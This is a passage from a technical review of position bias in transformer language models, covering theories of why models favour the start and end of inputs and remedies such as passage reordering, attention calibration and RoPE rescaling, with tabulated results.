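A is the matrix of attention weights, I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each position's influence, just as in the four-token example. But λ can differ between layers, and they measure it in the model instead of choosing a value:

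λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

Here x is the residual stream before the attention block, a is the block's output, and ‖ ‖ means length. If x has length 10, and a has length 2 and is at right angles to x, λ is about 0.11.

Their results for a finite number of layers mainly assume that, for any cut-off in the text, a later token gives no larger a share of its attention to the positions before the cut-off than an earlier token does. In RoPE models, about 0.42% of comparisons broke this rule, and only by tiny amounts. They prove that more layers then shift influence towards the start, while a smaller λ or an encoding that favours recent tokens shifts it towards the end.

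The paper also extends the collapse theorem to infinitely many layers. All influence ends up on the first token if the λ values add up to infinity, but later tokens keep some of their own influence if the sum is finite. Real models have finitely many layers, so we can't use this result to determine which case applies to a given model, but it explains why the total amount of attention matters more than depth alone.

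To test the theory, the researchers measured each position's influence in ten models with between 3 billion and 176 billion parameters, using texts from three collections, with each text cut to 256 tokens. They calculated how much a very small change to each position's embedding would change the probability of the predicted token. They then compared the predicted and measured profiles by how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other.

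| Share from attention | Average distance, as a share of the text | In tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.62 | about 158 |
| Always 50% | 0.60 | about 153 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | about 23 |

The result is most convincing for the five ALiBi models, where Herasimchyk and colleagues set every content score to zero, so the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured λ values. They couldn't do this with the five RoPE models, because RoPE rotates queries and keys that depend on content, so they used the trained model's own attention and value outputs, averaged over many texts. Those outputs already reflect training, so the good match shows how the effects of layers combine more than it shows what the architecture does by itself.

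In longer texts of 2,048 tokens, the theory was also closest to the measured profile in all ten models, though in two ALiBi models a fixed share of 50% was almost as good. Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the shorter test by blanking out one embedding at a time, which gave an average distance of 0.10. The two measures of influence differed by 0.06, so little of the remaining error can clearly be attributed to the theory.

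Researchers tested whether the theory could predict the effects of changing a model, which is harder than matching an existing one. They multiplied every attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and used the theory to predict whether the first and last tenths of the text would gain or lose influence. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured changes were small enough to be due to chance. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, weakening attention lowered the first tenth's share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, while the theory predicted 1.21. The theory tends to overstate the size of these changes because it ignores how later layers react.

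### The U before training

Because the λ values come from trained models, the U could still be a product of training. Chowdhury (2026) raises this objection in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and examines networks with random weights instead. In these networks, queries and keys are unrelated, so scores are close to zero and attention is almost uniform, as in the four-token example but over a longer text. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a vector with a random direction leaves its direction random.

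Let x be the position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers and no residual stream, Chowdhury derives the influence relative to an even spread:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at the position 1% of the way into the text and 0.69 at the midpoint. With 24 layers, the influence at the midpoint is about 10⁻²⁶, and Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone".

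The residual stream fills in most of this zone. If attention supplies a tenth of each layer's output, Chowdhury's formula for networks with residual connections gives the midpoint about 46% of the influence it would have if all positions had equal influence. Over 24 layers, the last token also keeps 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of the total influence through the residual connections alone. If attention supplies half of each layer's output, that fraction falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the rise at the end almost disappears. The U shape therefore depends on attention's share of each layer's output, even before training.

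In this theory, the rise at the end is also only one token wide. Influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last and then jumps at the last one, as Herasimchyk and colleagues also point out. In retrieval tests, the advantage can cover an entire passage near the end, which a one-token rise can't explain.

Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99, and so did the rankings with and without RoPE. Untrained GPT-2 models had the same U-shaped profile. This is good evidence that causal attention and residual connections produce this profile before training.

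The comparison with the pretrained Qwen2 is harder to interpret. Training increased the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest from about 100 to about 1,000. It also spread the peak at the end over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens and added sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents. The wide advantage for recent text therefore seems to be learned.

Chowdhury also trained a new copy for 100 steps, and the valley became deeper relative to the last token. This run was too short to show what full training would do.

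The formula also does not easily explain why Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start fades as the input fills the context window. In Chowdhury's model, a token's relative influence depends only on how far through the text it is, not on the text's length. RoPE could account for some of the fading, since it weakens the influence of distant tokens and the start is farther away in longer texts. But that effect depends on distance in tokens, whereas the fading they found followed the share of the window that was full.

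### What training asks for

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the U-shaped pattern is an adaptation to training. They used memory tests from psychology, in which people also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best.

Each input was a list of 64 random nouns, which models had to recall in one of three tasks:

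- In free recall, the model had to output all the nouns in any order, so training rewarded every position equally.
- In running span, a cue at the end asked for the last n nouns, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7. Every trial required the last noun, but only one in seven required the seventh from the end.
- In the combined task, the model had to do both.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B from random weights, using 100,000 lists for each task. After training on free recall, all three models recalled almost every noun. They showed primacy mainly in the order of recall, tending to start with the first nouns and continue forwards. The researchers had shuffled the target answers, so the training data did not favour this order.

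In the running span task, recall clearly favored nouns near the end. The combined task produced the U-shaped recall curve in both GPT-2 models. The middle nouns mattered as much for full recall in this task as they had in free recall alone, but GPT-2 recalled them less well. The extra demand to recall nouns near the end may have used some of the model's limited capacity. Llama still recalled almost all the nouns, although it now began its answers from both ends of the list.

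A second set of tests was closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The model read a list of 64 symbols, saw a short stretch of the list again and had to fill in the symbols that came next. When the stretch was equally likely to come from anywhere, or came mostly from near the end, all the models were close to perfect. When training combined these two conditions, GPT-2 again showed a marked U-shaped curve and Llama a much smaller one.

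These experiments show that training demands can create a U-shaped curve, because the architecture stayed the same while the task changed. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure whether ordinary pretraining has the same mixture of demands. It plausibly does, since predicting the next word usually depends heavily on nearby text but sometimes requires a name or fact from much earlier.

### Why an equal demand favours the start

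Free recall rewards every noun equally, so the training task alone can't explain why models begin with the first ones. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that reading in one direction caused this, and gave the same task to two other architectures.

One was T5, which has a separate encoder for reading the input. Every token in the encoder can attend to tokens on both sides, so early tokens don't get the advantage that a causal mask gives them. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list. The other was a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running summary. It had a strong primacy effect, with almost perfect recall near the start.

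The comparison supports the idea that reading in one direction promotes primacy, but it gives less support to the path-counting theory. In a simple recurrent network, each item has one route to the final summary, and the first item's route is the longest, so counting routes can't explain that network's primacy. T5 also differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

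### What happened without the sinks

Salvatore and colleagues then tested whether attention sinks support primacy. They found the attention layers in which the first token received an average weight above 0.8 and disrupted the output of those layers with dropout, which sets values to zero.

Disruption reduced free-recall performance most at the first token, but also across the rest of the list. It did not significantly change performance on running span. On the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped recall curve and recalled less from the entire list, while Llama's recall fell only near the start. The completion tests showed a similar pattern. Disruption had no significant effect when the answers came mostly from near the end, but it did when training had combined both demands. With uniform demands, it reduced the performance of the GPT-2 models but not of Llama.

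Disrupting attention to the first token affected recall of the whole list, while disrupting attention to other positions, as a control, harmed recall only around those positions. This suggests that the sink does more than help the model recall the first item.

However, the main intervention dropped the output of a whole layer, including that of any heads without a sink. Performance on the running span task may have survived because remembering up to seven recent words is easier than remembering 64. The results link the affected layers to long-range recall, but they don't prove that sinks cause primacy. If heads use sinks mainly to do nothing, the damage could also come from the extra disruption to the rest of the network.

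### Position effects layer by layer

Rahimi and colleagues also tracked how position effects in their ten-word windows change from layer to layer. Their method, layer conductance, gradually turns an empty input into the real one and adds up how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through each position at a given layer.

In early layers, the last two words supplied about 30% to 40% of the total, well above an even share of 20%. This share rose steadily with depth, and in the final layer the last word supplied almost all of the total. The contribution of the first words was highest in early layers, then levelled off at a lower value. Windows of 50 words showed the same pattern, with a deeper dip in the middle.

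This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' theory that deeper layers rely more on the first token, because the theory traces where the information in a deep vector originally came from, while layer conductance measures which position holds the information at that depth. The model computes its prediction from the last position, so all the useful information has to be there by the final layer, even if it came from the first word.

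The rise in recency bias is therefore partly an artifact of the measurement. The early layers are more informative because they favor both ends of the input before the final position has collected information from all the others.

The effect of position also depended on word type. Words such as "the" and "of" contributed relatively more near the end of the window, while nouns and verbs kept more of their influence near the start. A theory based only on position can't explain this difference, because the researchers moved the same words through every position.

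### Whether the dip is inevitable

Chowdhury calls the dip a "structural inevitability" in the paper's conclusion, but also writes that the bias is not insurmountable and that the paper's measure of influence does not measure retrieval accuracy. With these qualifications, the claim is narrower and much easier to defend.

Even the U-shaped influence profile isn't guaranteed. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example in which the last token attends mostly to the middle one. The example has a causal mask, a residual stream and attention that satisfies their assumption about cut-offs. With a total attention share of 2, the middle position has the most influence, contributing about 0.84, compared with about 0.02 for the first and 0.14 for the last.

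Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion with a different method. They treat the network's depth as continuous and work backwards through it to trace how sensitive the output is to each position. The causal mask can increase the influence of early positions, and the residual stream can preserve a bias towards late ones, but neither has to produce a U-shaped curve. The curve also depends on the model's weights, output task and data. This conclusion follows from the mathematics, although their simulations were very small, with 48 positions and four-dimensional vectors.

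A profile of average influence also doesn't show how attention selects tokens by content. A trained head can give most of its weight to one token because the content matches, wherever that token is. Suppose 999 tokens have equal scaled scores and a matching token scores 10 higher. The matching token gets 96% of the attention. If being in the middle lowers its score by 2, it still gets 75%.

The same penalty affects a weaker match much more. With a lead of 5 points, the key gets 13% of the attention, and losing 2 points cuts this to 2%. A bias in the scores could therefore do little harm when a question repeats the exact words of a fact, but a lot when the connection is less direct.

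*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) gives some evidence that attention connects position to accuracy. In a test with 50 key-value pairs, attention weights and accuracy changed with position in much the same way. The paper also identifies channels in the residual stream whose values rise or fall steadily with position, and attributes part of the bias to them. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their influence profiles and retrieval accuracy to future work.

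Uniform training demands offer the clearest way to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction if training rewards all positions equally | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention alone | better use of the start, especially in deep networks | this pattern in small lookup networks |
| Causal attention with a residual stream | often more influence from both ends, but no definite prediction about accuracy | no measurement of influence after such training |
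| Training demands in a model that reads forwards | a preference for the start but not the end | recall that began at the start, with almost perfect accuracy throughout |

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Salvatore and colleagues found a U-shaped accuracy curve when training placed equal demands on all positions. Both groups produced one by increasing the demand at the end or at both ends. This suggests that the advantage of recent text in retrieval comes largely from training. The preference for the start is more likely to be structural, because it appeared even when training did not favor the start.

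Llama-3.2-1B is the strongest counterexample to the claim that models with a causal mask and residual connections must lose accuracy in the middle of the input. After free-recall training, it recalled lists almost perfectly. But the lists had only 64 items, and near-perfect scores can hide a bias that would show up in a harder task.

A more decisive experiment would train a model on long texts, with questions whose answers are spread evenly over all positions, then measure both influence and accuracy. If influence kept its U shape while accuracy became flat, the architecture would still favour the two ends, but the model would have learned to retrieve from the middle. If accuracy still dipped in the middle even on difficult questions, the structural explanation would be much stronger.

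## Reducing position bias

Developers can reduce position bias by rearranging a model's input, changing how the model distributes attention as it runs, or training it differently. The simplest methods change only the input, so they also work with models whose weights are not public.

### Rearranging the input

If a model uses the start and end of its input best, a developer can place the most promising passages there. This helps only if the ranking is already good. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 test with 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.8% with the right passage first, 53.8% with it tenth and 61.1% on average over five positions. Suppose a ranking puts the right passage first with probability q and otherwise leaves it in the middle. The expected accuracy, in percent, is then

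53.8 + 22q

This is above 61.1 only if q is more than about a third. A poorer ranking does worse than a random order because it fills the best positions with distractors.

A model's attention is a poor guide to relevance. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) placed the relevant passage in the middle of 20 and ranked all the passages by the attention that the open model Vicuna-7B gave them. The relevant passage was among the top three only 20.5% of the time, compared with 15% for random guessing. Ranking the passages by how well each one predicted the question raised this to 58.2%.

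A good ranking can still fail if it moves the passage to a position that isn't actually favourable. Hsieh and colleagues also reordered 20 passages for another open model, Tulu-2-7B, and averaged accuracy over three starting positions of the right passage:

| Order of passages | Questions typed into Google | Questions about fictional people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 78.8% |
| Sorted by attention | 44.6% | 94.2% |
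| Sorted by the model's relevance ratings | 44.6% | 95.6% |
| Sorted by how well each passage predicts the question | 43.9% | 95.5% |

In the questions about fictional people, the distractors were random, so the right passage was easy to rank. Sorting by attention puts the top-ranked passage last, and Tulu scored 95.8% on these questions when the right passage was there. On the Google questions, it scored only 46.6% with the right passage last, so even a sort that always put the right passage last would have gained almost nothing.

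Position bias also distorts the attention used for sorting. Attention Sorting (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) therefore measures attention and reorders the passages several times. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one round with five on texts of about 28,000 tokens. In an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model, one round raised accuracy from 72.8% to 94.8%, and five rounds gave 95.5%. In another Llama 2 model with a strong bias towards recent text, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 47.2% after one round and 70.7% after five. Correcting the attention for position before a single sort gave 55.8%.

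An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper. It also chose the correction's settings using the test data. That should have favoured the correction, so the finding that it performs worse than repeated sorting is still credible for this model. However, five rounds of repeated sorting require five sorting passes and five generated answers.

Shortening the input avoids these extra passes, but it may remove the answer. With 10 passages instead of 20, Vicuna's accuracy on the Google questions rose from 47.3% to 54.8% when the right passage was in the middle, and from 56.6% to 60.4% on average. If the model can't answer without the right passage, the average gain disappears once the shorter list omits that passage for about 6% of questions.

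Stating the question both before and after the passages adds only a few tokens and lets the model process the passages with the question available, which the causal mask prevents when the question comes only at the end. Hsieh and colleagues did this in their tests, yet Vicuna's accuracy with 20 passages still fell from 71.9% to 47.3% when the right passage moved from first to tenth. They did not compare this with stating the question once, so repetition may have helped, but it did not remove the dip.

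### Subtracting the positional part of attention

Hsieh and colleagues' main remedy changes attention while the model runs. They assume that the attention a passage d receives at position k is roughly a sum:

attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k) + noise

The calibration then has four steps:

1. They put a fixed dummy passage at each position in turn and record the average attention its tokens receive. Its relevance is constant, so any differences show the effect of position.
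2. They record the attention that each real passage receives.
3. They subtract the dummy's attention at the same position, which leaves the passage's relevance plus a constant.
4. They turn these differences into shares with a softmax and rescale the attention to each passage accordingly. The total attention to the passages stays the same, as do the relative weights within each one.

Suppose the dummy receives 0.00050 attention per token at position 1 and 0.00020 at position 10, while the real passages there receive 0.00055 and 0.00030. The first passage receives more raw attention, but subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 0.00005 for the first and 0.00010 for the tenth. If these are the only two passages, a softmax with the paper's temperature of 0.00005 gives the first 27% of the attention and the tenth 73%.

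The sum is only an approximation. When one passage received more attention at position k than at position l, another passage did too in 83% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, ranking passages by Vicuna's calibrated attention put the right one in the top three 68.3% of the time, up from 20.5%. This is good evidence that the model often detects a relevant passage in the middle but gives it too little attention.

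Answers also improved, although sometimes at the expense of the start. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages:

| Model and questions | Calibration | First | Tenth | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google | No | 71.9% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Vicuna, Google | Yes | 66.4% | 56.2% | 51.8% | 58.1% |
| Tulu, Google | No | 56.9% | 35.3% | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu, Google | Yes | 57.2% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 53.9% |

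The method needs an extra pass through the model for every position, so 20 passages require 20 extra passes. Hsieh and colleagues changed only the last 16 of 32 layers, because changing early layers could make the output unstable. They also report that combining calibration with reordering consistently works best, but in their own results Tulu scored higher on the Google questions with calibration alone (53.9%) than with both (47.3%).

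*Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) applied the same idea to images. It used the attention of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text as input, to pick the right image from a set. Correcting for a fixed positional pattern raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.4%.

### Rescaling position indices

Another run-time remedy is to divide every position number that RoPE uses by a ratio r. This makes distant tokens appear closer, which weakens any preference for nearby text. But it also produces fractional positions that the model wasn't trained on.

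Another paper with the main title *Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the distances between tokens by a different ratio in each head. Its method, Ms-PoE, counts the tokens to which a head gives at least three times its average attention. Heads with many such tokens tend to follow relevant text wherever it moves, so they get ratios near 1.2, while the others get ratios of up to 1.8. For two tokens 3,000 positions apart, a ratio of 1.2 reduces the distance to 2,500, and a ratio of 1.8 reduces it to about 1,667.

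With ten passages, Ms-PoE raised Vicuna's accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% when the relevant passage was at the start, from 57.4% to 63.0% when it was in the middle, and from 64.8% to 67.2% when it was at the end. Assigning the same ratios to heads at random gave an average of 61.7%, slightly below the unmodified model's 62.1%, so the improvement depends on which heads get which ratios.

The benefit was much smaller in a newer model. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, compared Ms-PoE with their own method, LPES, which uses one ratio for each layer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, with 20 passages and moved the right one through the list:

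| Method | Start | 25% | Middle | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.4% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| Ms-PoE | 69.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| LPES | 69.6% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

LPES finds its ratios with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings so far. It limits the search by requiring the ratios to follow a smooth curve defined by four points. The search uses 200 examples and takes three to four hours on four H100 GPUs. The ratios then stay fixed, so the model runs as fast as before. Lv and colleagues found that Ms-PoE increased Vicuna's time per question from 0.71 to 1.03 seconds, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as free of overhead.

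The ratios found with the passage test also raised Qwen's average score on four other long-text tests from 58.7 to 62.7. But Vicuna's MMLU score fell by 0.9 points, so the change may slightly worsen performance on ordinary questions.

A remedy for position bias doesn't have to act on the original cause. Chowdhury argues that attempts to flatten position encodings misunderstand the problem, because untrained networks have a U-shaped influence profile even without RoPE. Yet LPES raised Qwen's accuracy in the middle of the context by 6.6 points by changing only position indices.

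### Training on evenly spread information

A developer can also build training data in which the needed fact is equally likely to appear at any position. List-recall experiments by Salvatore and colleagues support this idea, but only for models trained from scratch on short lists.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) uses distillation, in which a model learns to match a set of target outputs, to transfer ability from one position to another. For retrieval, it trained twice on 300 examples, with the relevant passage at four random positions from 1 to 20. These examples don't cover positions deep in a very long document, so a developer would need to test whether the benefit extends that far.

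A position encoding designed for long inputs does not ensure that a model uses all parts of a long input evenly. The Llama 2 model that five rounds of sorting helped so much has a 64,000-token window, extended with YaRN, but without sorting it answered only 35.8% of questions correctly at 28,000 tokens. The other Llama 2 model has a 32,000-token window and scored 72.8%, but it was also instruction-tuned, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

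### Position and language in embedding models

Search systems often use an embedding model to turn a whole document into one vector, which they compare with the vector of a query. If the document's vector mostly reflects its opening, a search may miss information further down.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and tried every order. They then measured the cosine similarity between the document's vector and each article's own vector. For documents of three articles, the multilingual model mGTE gave these averages:

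| Languages in order | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, English, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| German, German, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| German, English, English | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The bias towards the first article is much stronger in German than in English. In the mixed document, the later English articles are represented almost as well as the German one, so the model's bias towards English offsets most of its bias towards the start.

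The causal mask can't explain this bias, because tokens in these encoder models can attend in both directions. Schuhmacher and colleagues trace it partly to mGTE's pooling token, the special token whose final vector represents the document, which attends most to early text. But jina-v3, which averages the vectors of all the tokens instead, also favours the first article, so the pooling token can't be the only cause.

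Their remedy divides the text into blocks of, say, 128 tokens and makes the pooling token give every block the same total attention. It needs two passes regardless of the number of positions. The articles in monolingual documents became more evenly represented. When a German article came before English ones, however, removing the first position's advantage exposed the language bias, and the English articles ended up better represented than the German one.

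These tests measured similarity, not search results. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, tested actual retrieval and added a setting for the strength of the correction:

new weight = λ × equalised weight + (1 − λ) × original weight

They also left the pooling token's attention to itself unchanged. In the middle layers of mGTE, this token acts much like an attention sink, putting 80% to 89% of its attention on itself. The original method could cut that share to a sixth, which would multiply the other weights by about 5.6.

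The table shows results for the older bge-m3 and for Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model, with the correction applied in the last half of the layers. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right passage is nearer the top of the first ten results. The columns show which third of the passage contains the answer.

| Model | Strength λ | First third | Middle third | Last third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
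| bge-m3 | 0 | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| bge-m3 | 0.5 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| bge-m3 | 1 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0 | 88.5 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.5 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 79.1 |

Half strength gave the best average in both models. On a separate benchmark with ten languages, it reduced the effect of position in mGTE and bge-m3 at every document length and changed overall scores by −0.1 to +2.3 points. The correction makes encoding 6% to 9% slower, but a search system encodes its documents in advance, so searches take no longer.

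### When a flatter curve is worse

A remedy can make accuracy more even simply by lowering it at the best positions. Suppose a model starts with the accuracies in the top row, and two remedies change them as follows:

| | Start | Middle | End | Average | Worst | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 80% | 73.3% | 60% | 20 points |
| Remedy A | 62% | 60% | 62% | 61.3% | 60% | 2 points |
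| Remedy B | 82% | 70% | 80% | 77.3% | 70% | 12 points |

Remedy A nearly closes the performance gap between positions but doesn't improve performance at any of them. Remedy B leaves a larger gap but performs at least as well as Remedy A at every position. Researchers should therefore report both average performance and performance at the worst position.

Zhang and colleagues got a result close to remedy A when they divided all of Vicuna's position indices by 2.5. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of three positions shrank from 7.4 points to 2.5, but accuracy in the middle rose by only 0.1 points and average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 58.0%.

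Raising the score at the worst position can also lower the average. At full strength, the correction for bge-m3 raised the score at the worst position from 71.9 to 77.2 but lowered the average from 79.7 to 78.2. That could be a reasonable trade for a search engine over newspaper pages, where the order of the articles is often arbitrary, but a poor one for documents that usually state their main point first.
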